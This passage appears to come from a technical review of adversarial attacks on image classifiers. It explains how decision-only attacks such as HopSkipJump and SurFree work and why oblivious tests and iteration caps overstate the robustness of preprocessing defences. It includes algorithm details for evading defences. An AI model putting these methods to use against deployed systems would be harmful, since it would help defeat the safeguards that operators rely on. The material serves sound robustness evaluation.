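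Gradient masking can't explain the increase, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The labels therefore stay the same, and so does every decision of the Boundary Attack to keep or reject an image. Distillation may have moved the boundary a little further from the images, or the attack may have stopped further from the true minimum on the distilled network. The increase could also be due to chance, since separately trained networks differ somewhat and the paper reports only one pair per dataset. Running C&W on the logits of both networks would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports only FGSM and the Boundary Attack for this comparison.

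Even so, the test shows that distillation made the networks much less robust than it had appeared to. The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at distances of the same order as before distillation, although FGSM's failure had suggested that there were none nearby.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack gets little information from each query. When it rejects an image, it doesn't use the fact that this direction leads back to the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Its attack, HopSkipJump, starts from a misclassified image and repeats three operations.

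The attack runs a binary search along the line between the misclassified image and the original. It queries the midpoint, which becomes the new misclassified end if its label is wrong and the new correctly classified end otherwise. Repeated halving gives an image x that is still misclassified but lies almost on the boundary. For an input with n values, the search stops when the remaining interval is less than n^(−3/2) of the original line, which takes 26 queries for 150,528 values.

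**Estimating the normal.** The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the point a short distance δ from x in each direction. Let φ be +1 if the label at a point is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The attack adds directions that keep the wrong label and subtracts those that restore the right one, so the sum tends to point away from the region where the classifier is right. Chen and his co-authors prove that the expected direction of g approaches the true normal as δ approaches zero, provided x is exactly on the boundary.

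Binary search leaves x slightly on the wrong side, so more probes return +1 than −1. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

If 70 of 100 probes keep the wrong label, φ̄ is 0.4. Those 70 directions then get a weight of 0.6 each and the other 30 get −1.4 each, so each direction with the rarer result counts for more.

**Step.** The attack moves x in the direction of the estimate. In iteration t, the step size starts at the current distance from the original image divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the model misclassifies the new point. This step takes the image further from the original, but the next binary search usually finds a closer point on the boundary.

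In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack starts from (0.5, 0.2). Binary search brings it to (0.5, 0.375), at a distance of 0.125. If the estimate of the normal is exact, the attack then steps to (0.425, 0.275), and binary search from there reduces the distance to 0.105. Another iteration reduces it to 0.102, close to the true minimum of 0.1.

Each iteration of HopSkipJump uses many queries. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with √t, where t is the iteration number, to make later estimates more accurate. On a 224 × 224 colour image, 1,000 queries allow only about five iterations, and 25,000 allow about 50. Iteration counts in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with query counts in another.

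Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each small dataset and 100 from ImageNet. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks against ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a small convolutional network for MNIST.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
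| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is largest at small budgets. On MNIST, the two attacks are almost level by 20,000 queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000 queries, the most Chen and colleagues allowed. Its median of 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that the Boundary Attack reached on ResNet-50 in Brendel's comparison, after far more queries. The images and set-ups differ, so the ratio is only rough, but it shows that a perturbation can still be much larger than necessary after 25,000 queries.

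Small query budgets matter in practice because online services can limit the rate of requests. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours for one image. A team testing its own pipeline has no such limit and pays only for the computation.

### Sign-OPT, QEBA and SurFree

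Later attacks are mostly designed to get more information from each query. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches over directions from the original image, instead of over images, for the one in which the label changes at the shortest distance. An earlier version measured this distance by binary search for every direction it tried, which took tens of queries each time. Sign-OPT uses a single query to check whether a slightly different direction is better, by submitting the image that lies in the new direction at the old distance. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. Each update combines the results of 200 such checks.

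On 100 ImageNet images, Sign-OPT reached an average L2 distance of 2.99 within 30,000 queries and 1.21 within 160,000. The Boundary Attack reached 17.40 and 4.62 with the same budgets. C&W, which has full access to the network, reached 1.51. Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had comparable query efficiency, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended at a smaller distance.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's three operations but draws the probes from a smaller set of directions. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried coarse noise enlarged to the size of the image, patterns made only of low frequencies, and directions common among the gradients of other classifiers. The first two work because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. In targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images with 20,000 queries, the three versions brought the mean squared change below 0.0001 for 66%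 to 70% of the pairs, while HopSkipJump did so for 28%. However, the restriction can keep QEBA from reaching the closest adversarial example, which may need changes that the smaller set doesn't contain.

SurFree uses no queries to estimate a normal. It picks a random plane through the original image and the current boundary point, and searches along the circle whose diameter joins these two points. If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, the boundary point in the plane closest to the original lies on this circle. In the two-pixel example, the circle through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.375) passes through the minimum at (0.44, 0.42). The attack tries up to six angles and uses binary search to refine the one that works. If none works, it moves on to another plane.

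SurFree is quick at first. In tests by Maho and colleagues on 350 ImageNet images, it got within an L2 distance of 10 of the original in 500 queries for 44% of images, compared with 32% for QEBA and 13% for HopSkipJump. By 10,000 queries, QEBA was ahead, with a mean distance of 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. The attack that does best with few queries may therefore be the wrong choice for an evaluator who can run many.

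More recent work has kept the same outline. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual workflow as finding a point on the boundary and then improving it from label feedback. Some newer attacks also use gradients from a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker controls. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses them in the search over directions, as does PARS-OPT, from *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). The latter paper reports that PARS-OPT and a version without a surrogate used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks. A surrogate that lacks the pipeline's preprocessor may lead to poor directions, but the attack still uses the real pipeline's labels to check whether an image is adversarial.

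### Why gradient masking does not stop these attacks

Gradient masking leaves the decision boundary in place, and decision-only attacks need only the labels on either side of it. Every query passes through the real preprocessor, so these attacks, unlike BPDA, don't need to approximate it.

HopSkipJump uses labels alone to estimate the direction of the boundary near one point. This is sometimes called a gradient estimate, which can be confusing because it can be useful even if the pipeline has no gradient. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST by attacking a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, behind a preprocessor that turned every pixel fully black or white.

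### What does slow them down

The number of input values is one obstacle. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, so a single probe reveals very little about it. Li and colleagues calculate how well the HopSkipJump estimate lines up with the true normal when the probes are perpendicular to each other and very short. The expected cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one, is

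c · √(B/n)

where c is between 0.64 and 1. With 100 probes on an image of this size, the cosine is only about 0.02. Because of the square root, four times as many probes only double it, and a cosine of 0.5 would take at least 37,000 probes at a single boundary point. The attacks still make progress because they can repeat many rough steps. QEBA's smaller set of directions has a sixteenth as many dimensions and, in the paper's experiments, held about half of the gradient's length. By the same formula, this doubles the cosine for the same number of probes.

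Preprocessors also cause difficulty when they map different inputs to the same output. The length of a HopSkipJump probe is the current distance divided by n. At a distance of 10 on a 224 × 224 colour image, this is less than a fiftieth of one brightness level, so a pipeline that rounds its input to 256 levels removes most of the change. Li and colleagues had this problem with two online face-recognition services that accepted only rounded images. They rounded each probe before sending it and calculated the estimate from the change that remained. Longer probes are more likely to survive rounding, but they make the estimate less accurate where the boundary is curved.

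Rounding can also trap an attack far from the closest adversarial example. Suppose the two-pixel pipeline rounds each value to the nearest tenth, so the true minimum distance is 0.071. If HopSkipJump starts directly below the original, at (0.5, 0.2), binary search takes it to a point just under (0.5, 0.35), where the second value rounds down to 0.3. Small changes to the first value have no effect because it still rounds to 0.5. The estimated normal therefore points straight down, and the binary search returns to the same place after every step. The attack reports a distance of 0.15, more than twice the true minimum.

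The Boundary Attack can get stuck at the same point. Any short sideways step raises the second value above 0.35 and restores the right label. The attack then reduces δ, which makes escape less likely. A sideways step of about 0.06 to the left would have worked, because the first value would then have rounded to 0.4. Starting again from (0.2, 0.2) also works, since binary search along that line leads directly to the true minimum. Evaluators should therefore run these attacks from several starting images and keep the smallest distance. An attacker who knows the preprocessor can also adapt the search to it.

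Random preprocessing causes a different problem, because the same image may get different labels on different queries. Binary search never revisits a decision, so one misleading label can send it to the wrong part of the line. If each of 26 labels had a 5% chance of being misleading, there would be only about a 26% chance that none of them was. Misleading labels are more likely close to the boundary, where the search makes most of its queries. The Boundary Attack may also keep an image because the pipeline misclassified it once, even if the pipeline usually classifies it correctly.

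Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable on a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points around its input. They made the attack work again by stopping the binary search much earlier, at 1% of the line. In *PopSkipJump* (2021), Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause redesigned the attack for classifiers whose answers are randomized.

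## Why does preprocessing seem to remove minimal perturbations so easily?

Many studies test a preprocessing defence by computing adversarial examples on the bare classifier, passing them through the preprocessor, and counting how many regain the right label. This evaluation is called oblivious because the attack ignores the preprocessor. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, state the underlying criterion that a defence works on an adversarial image if the classifier gives the processed version the same label as the original. Recovery rates are often high for examples from minimal-perturbation attacks. But a high rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the defence may barely increase the perturbation size an attacker needs to fool the whole pipeline.

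### A defence that removes the minimal example

The two-pixel classifier used earlier is correct when the score 3a + 4b − 3 is positive. A perfect minimal-perturbation attack starting from the original image (0.5, 0.5) ends just past (0.44, 0.42), at a distance of 0.1. If a preprocessor then rounds each value to the nearest quarter, both 0.44 and 0.42 become 0.5, so the classifier receives the original image and labels it correctly, giving a recovery rate of 100%.

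An attacker who knows about the rounding only has to lower one value to just under 0.375, where it rounds to 0.25. Lowering b this way gives the rounded image (0.5, 0.25), which has a score of −0.5. The distance is just over 0.125, and lowering a instead works equally well. The defence removes every minimal example computed on the undefended classifier, but it raises the true minimum distance only from 0.1 to 0.125. An attacker who can change the image by 0.13 will succeed with or without the defence.

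### Why these examples are fragile

A minimal-perturbation attack stops just past the boundary, because going further would make the perturbation larger than necessary. Suppose it stops at (0.439, 0.419), where the score is −0.007. Raising b by 0.002, about half a brightness level, makes the score positive again. A tiny change in a random direction would restore the label only about half the time, because it is equally likely to move the image further past the boundary. But blurring and compression tend to discard the faint detail that makes up a perturbation, so they usually move the image back towards the original.

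Preprocessing defences don't have to remove much. Rony and colleagues measured mean L2 distances of about 0.15 on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.7 of a brightness level.

Fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD can use their whole budget even when a smaller perturbation would cause a misclassification. On the two-pixel image, FGSM with ε = 0.2 produces (0.3, 0.3), which rounds to (0.25, 0.25) and is still misclassified.

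Pestana and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers recover from both kinds of attack when defended. One defence was ResUpNet, a network that tries to restore an image's brightness information before classification. Without a defence, the DDN and PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers to 0% on a set of easily perturbed images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the same set when ResUpNet processes the images first.

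| Classifier | No attack | DDN (minimal perturbation) | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 41.4% | 31.8% | 12.0% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.0% | 72.6% | 37.0% | 6% |

The classifiers kept 77% to 86% of the accuracy they had on unaltered images with the same defence after DDN, and 7% to 14% after the larger PGD attack. This comparison can't separate the effect of stopping near the decision boundary from the effect of a smaller perturbation, because the PGD examples probably differed in both.

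Recovery also depends on the preprocessor and the test images. When Pestana and colleagues used BaRT, which applies a random sequence of transformations, the three classifiers were right on only 4% to 22% of the DDN examples. After PGD with ε = 0.04, ResNet-50 behind ResUpNet was right on 6% of the first set of images and 79.2% of a second set, which the researchers had selected for being hard to perturb. An evaluator who picks many such images will overrate the defence.

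### JPEG compression and SHIELD

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* used the oblivious test on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. It attacked the classifier alone with FGSM and DeepFool, then compressed the perturbed images at various JPEG qualities before classifying them. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success fell most steeply at quality 100, the mildest setting. Stronger compression helped up to a point, after which errors increased again, perhaps because the compression itself was causing some of them.

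The paper offers two explanations for the steep fall. DeepFool may concentrate its changes in the colour information, which JPEG stores at reduced resolution whatever the quality setting. The paper also argues that DeepFool's perturbation is easy to remove because it is minimal. If the colour explanation is right, the result is specific to JPEG. If the perturbation's small size is the reason, many other kinds of light processing would have worked too, and the result mainly shows where DeepFool stops. Testing a different but equally mild change on the same images would have helped to distinguish the two.

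In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) built a larger defence on the same idea. The defence compresses each 8 × 8 block of an image at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. It then passes the image to several classifiers that the team had "vaccinated", meaning retrained on compressed images.

They tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In their test with C&W and DeepFool, the attacker had all the parameters of a classifier trained on ordinary images but was "unaware of the defense strategy", so the attacks never ran on the defended system. The attacks cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to around 10%, and plain JPEG compression removed up to 98% of the damage.

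It is less clear which attack setting SHIELD's own 94% figure describes. The abstract reports that SHIELD eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks, but the caption to the C&W and DeepFool results gives 94% as its performance in that test, where the attacker knew the parameters.

Das and colleagues call C&W and DeepFool strong attacks because they find small perturbations, but small perturbations are also easier to remove. In an oblivious test, a better minimal-perturbation attack can therefore make a defence look better. They also report that JPEG compression became less effective against FGSM as the perturbation grew.

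### Decision-only attacks on the bare classifier

Decision-only attacks can query the whole pipeline, but only if the evaluator runs them against it. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested several black-box attacks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *From Attack to Defense*, using three preprocessors: rounding to 4 bits, median smoothing, and JPEG at quality 75. They concluded that Boundary Attacks "are ineffective across all defenses and datasets", although they did not run JPEG on the two CIFAR datasets.

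The paper doesn't state which system the attacks queried, but its results suggest it was the undefended classifier. Attack success starts at 100% and falls when the preprocessor is added. If the Boundary Attack had queried the defended pipeline, every image it returned would have fooled that pipeline, because all three preprocessors are deterministic. Any benefit from the defence would then have appeared as a larger adversarial distance, not a lower success rate.

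Juraev and colleagues attribute their result to attacks stopping soon after an image crosses the decision boundary. In their example, HopSkipJump made ResNet-152 label an airship as a sea cucumber with 63.02% confidence, and median smoothing and JPEG compression each restored the correct label with nearly 100% confidence. The image contained 28.6% noise by their measure, which is based on structural similarity, so an adversarial example can evidently be easy to undo even when it is far from the original image.

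Their explanation doesn't fit all their results. They say SimBA, an attack that uses the classifier's scores, stops in the same way, but none of the preprocessors reduced its success by much. SimBA's steps may have moved the images further past the boundary before it stopped.

### When fixed-budget examples fail or survive

Examples from fixed-budget attacks can be fragile too. *MissClick* used PGD with an L∞ limit of 16/255 to make models click in the wrong place on a screenshot. On the model UGround, the untargeted attack succeeded 72.93% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 16.83% and blurring to 13.09%. The targeted attack, which must move the click into a chosen region, fell from 62.67% to 3.75% with JPEG compression and 2.25% with blurring.

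These perturbations seem to depend on fine details of the model they were made for. Perturbations computed on OS-Atlas misled UGround, a different model, only 17.01% of the time, even without preprocessing.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how far an attack on the wrong system can distort the results. They studied a classifier that reads beam-loss signals to help align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its preprocessing is not a defence. It rescales each signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length. The researchers ran PGD with and without knowledge of these steps, and checked every example on the real pipeline. These are their results with ART, one of the two attack libraries they used:

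| Attack | Robust accuracy reported by the tool | Robust accuracy on the real pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Models both steps | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Treats the rescaling as fixed | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Ignores the padding | 71.6% | 91.9% |

Across both libraries, the two incomplete attacks produced gaps of 9 to 23 percentage points between the tool's figure for robust accuracy and the pipeline's. Many of their examples relied on changes that the real system would not allow or would undo, such as altered values in the padding, so the tool's figure was too low. The pipeline's figure was too high because the attacks had used up their search on examples that could not work. An evaluator who used only the attack that ignores padding would have reported 91.9%, although the better-informed attack showed that robust accuracy was at most 83.8%.

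In other tests, most oblivious examples survive. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six preprocessors on FGSM examples made against ResNet50 and two networks designed for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The best recovery rates were 52.23% for ResNet50, 25.99% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0, all at the smallest perturbation tested. For MobileNetV2, recovery stayed below 9% at every larger size.

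The recovery rate for EfficientNetB0 is doubtful. Rounding pixel values to 4 bits left the network 57% accurate on unaltered images but recovered only 0.2% of the attacked ones. At the stated perturbation size, about 99% of pixel values should round to the same level with or without the attack, so the two results should have been close. The perturbation may have been larger than intended when it reached the network. Mukta and colleagues report that EfficientNetB0's internal input scaling distorted their image-quality measurements, but they do not connect this with the recovery rates.

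They call their recovery rates upper bounds because an attacker who knew about the defence could do better. So if a defence does poorly even in an oblivious test, where the attacker doesn't know about it, that is strong evidence against the defence, provided the experiment is sound.

### What a higher κ can repair

Raising the C&W parameter κ pushes examples further past the boundary, which makes them less fragile. On the two-pixel image, κ = 0.3 moves the example to (0.404, 0.372), a distance of 0.16. Rounding to quarters now gives (0.5, 0.25), and the label stays wrong. The evaluator learns that the defence can fail, even though the attack did not account for the rounding. But 0.16 is 28% above the true minimum of 0.125, so the defence still looks stronger than it is.

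Multiplying the original perturbation by 1.6 produces the same image. Das and colleagues used neither remedy. They kept κ at 0 because higher values took too much computation, and they did not enlarge finished perturbations because this would violate the attacks' optimisation criteria. The second reason is good when measuring the bare classifier's adversarial distance, but not when testing a defence, because the relevant distance is then the pipeline's.

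A higher κ also doesn't correct the direction of the attack. Suppose another two-pixel classifier is right when 5a − 4b − 0.4 is positive, and a preprocessor replaces both values with their average. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.1. C&W on the classifier alone lowers a and raises b, but these changes largely cancel out in the average. As κ increases, the example moves further in this direction until the values reach their limits of 0 and 1. The average never falls below 0.45, and the pipeline's label changes only below 0.4, so the recovery rate is 100% at every κ.

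Lowering both values by just over 0.1 does fool this pipeline, at a distance of 0.141. The blur helps, since the bare classifier's adversarial distance is only 0.016. But an evaluator who tried one κ after another would wrongly conclude that no attack works, because only an attack that takes the blur into account finds the right direction.

### When an oblivious test is fair

An oblivious test can measure only how well the system withstands an attacker who doesn't know about the preprocessor. For example, an attacker might prepare images using a public classifier and submit them to a service that compresses its inputs. Preprocessing may be an easy way to stop many such attacks, and studies that state this assumption, as SHIELD and *MissClick* do, give meaningful results.

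Even for this purpose, a minimal-perturbation attack with κ = 0 is a poor choice. Researchers use such attacks to measure the distance to the decision boundary, but a real attacker has little reason to stop exactly there if a slightly larger change would go unnoticed and work more reliably. A fairer test would set a maximum perturbation size, let the unaware attacker use all of it, and report robust accuracy at that size. The result would still apply only until the attacker identifies the preprocessor.

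## How can a cap on iterations make a defence look robust?

Most attacks improve their result over many iterations, and the evaluator caps the number. If an attack reaches the cap while it is still improving, some of the measured robustness comes from the cap rather than the defence. This can happen even when the attack accounts for the whole pipeline. Preprocessing defences make it more likely because they can slow both gradient and decision-only attacks.

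### What each attack has when it stops

A fixed-budget attack that stops early usually produces no adversarial example. The two-pixel classifier used earlier is right while its score, 3a + 4b − 3, is positive, and the original image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. Suppose the evaluator allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, and PGD starts at the original image and moves each value by 0.01 per iteration. Each iteration lowers the score by 0.07. After five iterations the score is 0.15 and the label is still right, so an evaluator who stops there counts the image as robust. Three more iterations would have changed the label with a perturbation of 0.08, which is within the budget.

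C&W runs one loop inside another, and a cap on either can make it fail. The outer loop searches over c, and on the two-pixel image it first succeeds at the third value. An evaluator who allowed only two values would record that the attack failed on an image whose adversarial distance is 0.1. For some MNIST images the best c is 32, which the search doesn't reach until its sixth value.

The inner loop is the run of Adam at one value of c. Suppose Adam changes each variable w by about 0.01 per iteration, which changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005. After ten iterations both pixel values have dropped by about 0.05 and the score is 0.15, so the attack fails. It needs 15 iterations to change the label. Raising c doesn't help, because Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps stay about the same length. The search still raises c after every failure. If the cap is slightly higher, only the runs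 with a large c may reach the boundary in time, and those runs give the least weight to distance. C&W can therefore fail outright or succeed with an unnecessarily large perturbation.

A decision-only attack holds a misclassified image throughout its search, so it succeeds on every image whatever the cap. The cap matters when the evaluator counts an image as fooled only if the perturbation is smaller than a threshold. Carlini and colleagues accept this practice as long as the evaluator states the threshold, but an image then counts as robust if the cap stops the search too early, even if more iterations would have brought the perturbation below the threshold.

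For example, suppose the Boundary Attack starts from random noise at an L2 distance of 60 from the original. Each accepted proposal shortens the distance by 1%, and the attack accepts a quarter of its proposals. After n proposals the distance is

60 × 0.99^(n/4)

| Proposals | Accepted | Distance | Verdict at a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | robust |
| 1,000 | 250 | 4.9 | robust |
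| 1,500 | 375 | 1.4 | robust |
| 1,632 | 408 | 0.99 | fooled |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.39 | fooled |

The pipeline is the same in every row, but the verdict changes from robust to fooled between 1,500 and 2,000 proposals. The verdict also depends on how far from the image the attack starts. A second image, with a starting distance of 30, reaches 0.69 after 1,500 proposals and counts as fooled, while the first still counts as robust. With a cap of 1,500 proposals, robust accuracy mainly measures how far the random starting noise was from the image.

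A real Boundary Attack takes much longer than this because it slows down as it approaches the original image. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million passes per image on ResNet-50. The same reversal appears in Chen and colleagues' results on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. At a threshold of 0.5, a common choice for this dataset, more than half of the images would count as robust after 5,000 queries of the Boundary Attack and fewer than half after 20,000.

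### Why iteration counts don't compare

Papers often give every attack the same number of iterations, which is unfair because some iterations involve far more work than others. HopSkipJump, for example, sends more probes in each iteration than in the one before. The table shows roughly how much work 1,000 iterations take for one image.

| Attack | Cost of 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes |
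| C&W with nine values of c | 9,000 forward and 9,000 backward passes |
| Boundary Attack | 1,000 to 2,000 queries |
| HopSkipJump | about 2.1 million queries |

The Boundary Attack uses one query per proposal, or two if the software checks the sideways step separately, while HopSkipJump uses many queries per iteration. A limit of 1,000 iterations is therefore generous for HopSkipJump but far too low for the Boundary Attack.

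HopSkipJump's code has a setting called "maxnumevals", which limits only the queries for estimating the gradient in a single iteration, according to the instructions that Chen and colleagues publish with the code. The setting can be mistaken for a limit on the total number of queries. Anyone comparing HopSkipJump with another attack has to add their own counter for that total.

Gradient attacks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Some restart several times or tune their own settings within an iteration, so Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes instead of iterations. Some implementations of C&W compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. With a fixed number of passes, these implementations can run only two-thirds as many steps.

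Random restarts can also use up the iteration budget. The original implementation of APGD, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm (the sum of all the changes), while the version in the ART library scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allowed passes at one perturbation size, so the run ended before the attack had tried smaller ones.

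### Ensemble diversity

The clearest published case of an unfinished attack involves a training defence that combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong labels, in the hope that one perturbation will not fool them all. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 for L∞ perturbations of size 0.01.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) saw nothing in the training method that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. They also noticed two oddities in the published results. The defence appeared to beat one of the best networks trained on adversarial examples, by 30.4% to 27.8%, at a perturbation size of 0.02. BIM, an attack that differs from PGD only in starting from the original image instead of a random point nearby, tended to do better than PGD.

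Both attacks had run for ten iterations with a step size of a tenth of the budget ε, so each pixel could move by at most ε in total. That is just enough to get from the original value to either limit. PGD's random start may put a pixel near the wrong limit, almost 2ε from where it needs to be, and ten steps can't cover that distance. This may be why PGD did worse.

Tramèr and colleagues took the published code and networks and changed the attack a little at a time:

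| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published (10 iterations) | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Almost half of the drop came from the larger step size, with no extra iterations. An iteration count is therefore hard to interpret without the step size. Carlini and colleagues give the general rule that an attack needs more iterations for larger perturbations and fewer for larger steps.

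PGD stopped improving above 250 iterations, having found no adversarial examples for a tenth of the images. More starting points and a different kind of attack, Brendel-Bethge, found them for all the rest. Brendel-Bethge needed only 20 steps per attempt because it starts from images that are already misclassified. An evaluator who checked only whether PGD had converged would have wrongly concluded that those images were robust, because convergence shows only that running the same attack for longer won't help.

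The original evaluation also included C&W with 1,000 iterations. Tramèr and colleagues consider this "on the low side" because C&W must also search for c.

### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed another training defence, which pushes a network to give similar logits for an image and an adversarial version of it. The paper claimed the best accuracy at the time against attackers with full access to the network, reporting 27.9% on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 16/255 and a random target label.

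Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first raised the number of PGD steps in the defenders' evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. With an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

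The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may come from different models. The developers acknowledged the result when Engstrom and colleagues wrote to them, but replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore can't be attributed to the number of steps alone. The comparison between 20 and 100 steps used the same released models, so it doesn't have this problem.

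To find out why the attack took so long, Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and more uneven close to the original image. Gradient descent needed more steps there than on an ordinary network, but it still reached the target label. At 16/255 both networks had an accuracy of roughly 0%. The defence had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them, so an evaluator who capped the attack at 20 steps could easily mistake the slowdown for robustness.

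A preprocessor can slow an attack in the same way, although neither of these defences is one. With rounding, for example, BPDA may take many steps before any value rounds to a different level, and until then the classifier's input stays the same.

### A weak C&W attack in a test of blurring

An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute gives an example that does involve preprocessing. Campbell and Lasselle (2024), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, an unreviewed report, tested Gaussian blurring and three other defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and runs from 0 to 1. Before adding any defence, they ran four attacks on the bare networks. These are the scores for three of them:

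| Attack on the undefended network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| C&W | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

With no limit on the perturbation, C&W should have fooled the GTSRB network on nearly every image. Campbell and Lasselle suggest that the attack ended its binary search before it found a good value of c because the images were complex and the network was robust. It is plausible that the search ended early, although they don't report how many iterations they used or how many values of c they tried. Robustness is a poor explanation, since DeepFool reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.02.

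If a blurred pipeline had scored 0.5 under this C&W attack, it would have looked much stronger than under DeepFool, even though the undefended network already scored 0.46. An evaluator can catch this problem by first running the attack on the undefended network. If the attack fails there, its results are weak evidence about the defence.

Campbell and Lasselle found that blurring worked best against DeepFool and an attack that swaps pixels, and less well against C&W and iterative FGSM. They attribute this to the first two attacks leaving images very close to the decision boundary. But a C&W attack with κ = 0 should also end very close to the boundary if it is allowed to finish. If their C&W examples did lie further away, that would be another sign that the attack stopped before finding the smallest perturbation.

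### When more iterations seem to help the defence

Giving an attack more iterations can also make a defence look better. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, studied several ways of smoothing an image before classification. They ran PGD on 39,156 ImageNet images that ResNet-152 classified correctly, and set the strength of each smoothing method to whatever worked best against 20 iterations of PGD. At that setting, an edge-preserving blur kept accuracy at 72.2% for perturbations of up to 0.01 and 55.5% for perturbations of up to 0.05.

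Tang and colleagues then varied the number of PGD iterations from 1 to 100. As the attack ran longer, accuracy with smoothing fell and then rose again, while accuracy without smoothing kept falling until it settled at a low level. They call the rebound surprising and suggest that it reflects the real relationship between attacks and defences applied at test time.

A simpler explanation is that Tang and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on ResNet-152 alone, stored them, and smoothed them afterwards. The extra iterations raised the loss of the bare network, not that of the pipeline. If a preprocessor averages two pixels, the attack's early steps might lower both and fool the pipeline. Later steps might raise the bare network's loss further by leaving one pixel below its original value and the other above it. These changes cancel out in the average, so the pipeline gets the label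 right again. Later PGD steps may similarly add fine detail that affects ResNet-152's output but disappears when the image is smoothed.

Two features of the experiment make the rebound harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues stored the PGD images as JPEG files, which added a second preprocessor that the attack did not account for. They also switched at 50 iterations from the full set of images to a subset of 5,000 to save time, which they say caused a bump in the curve there.

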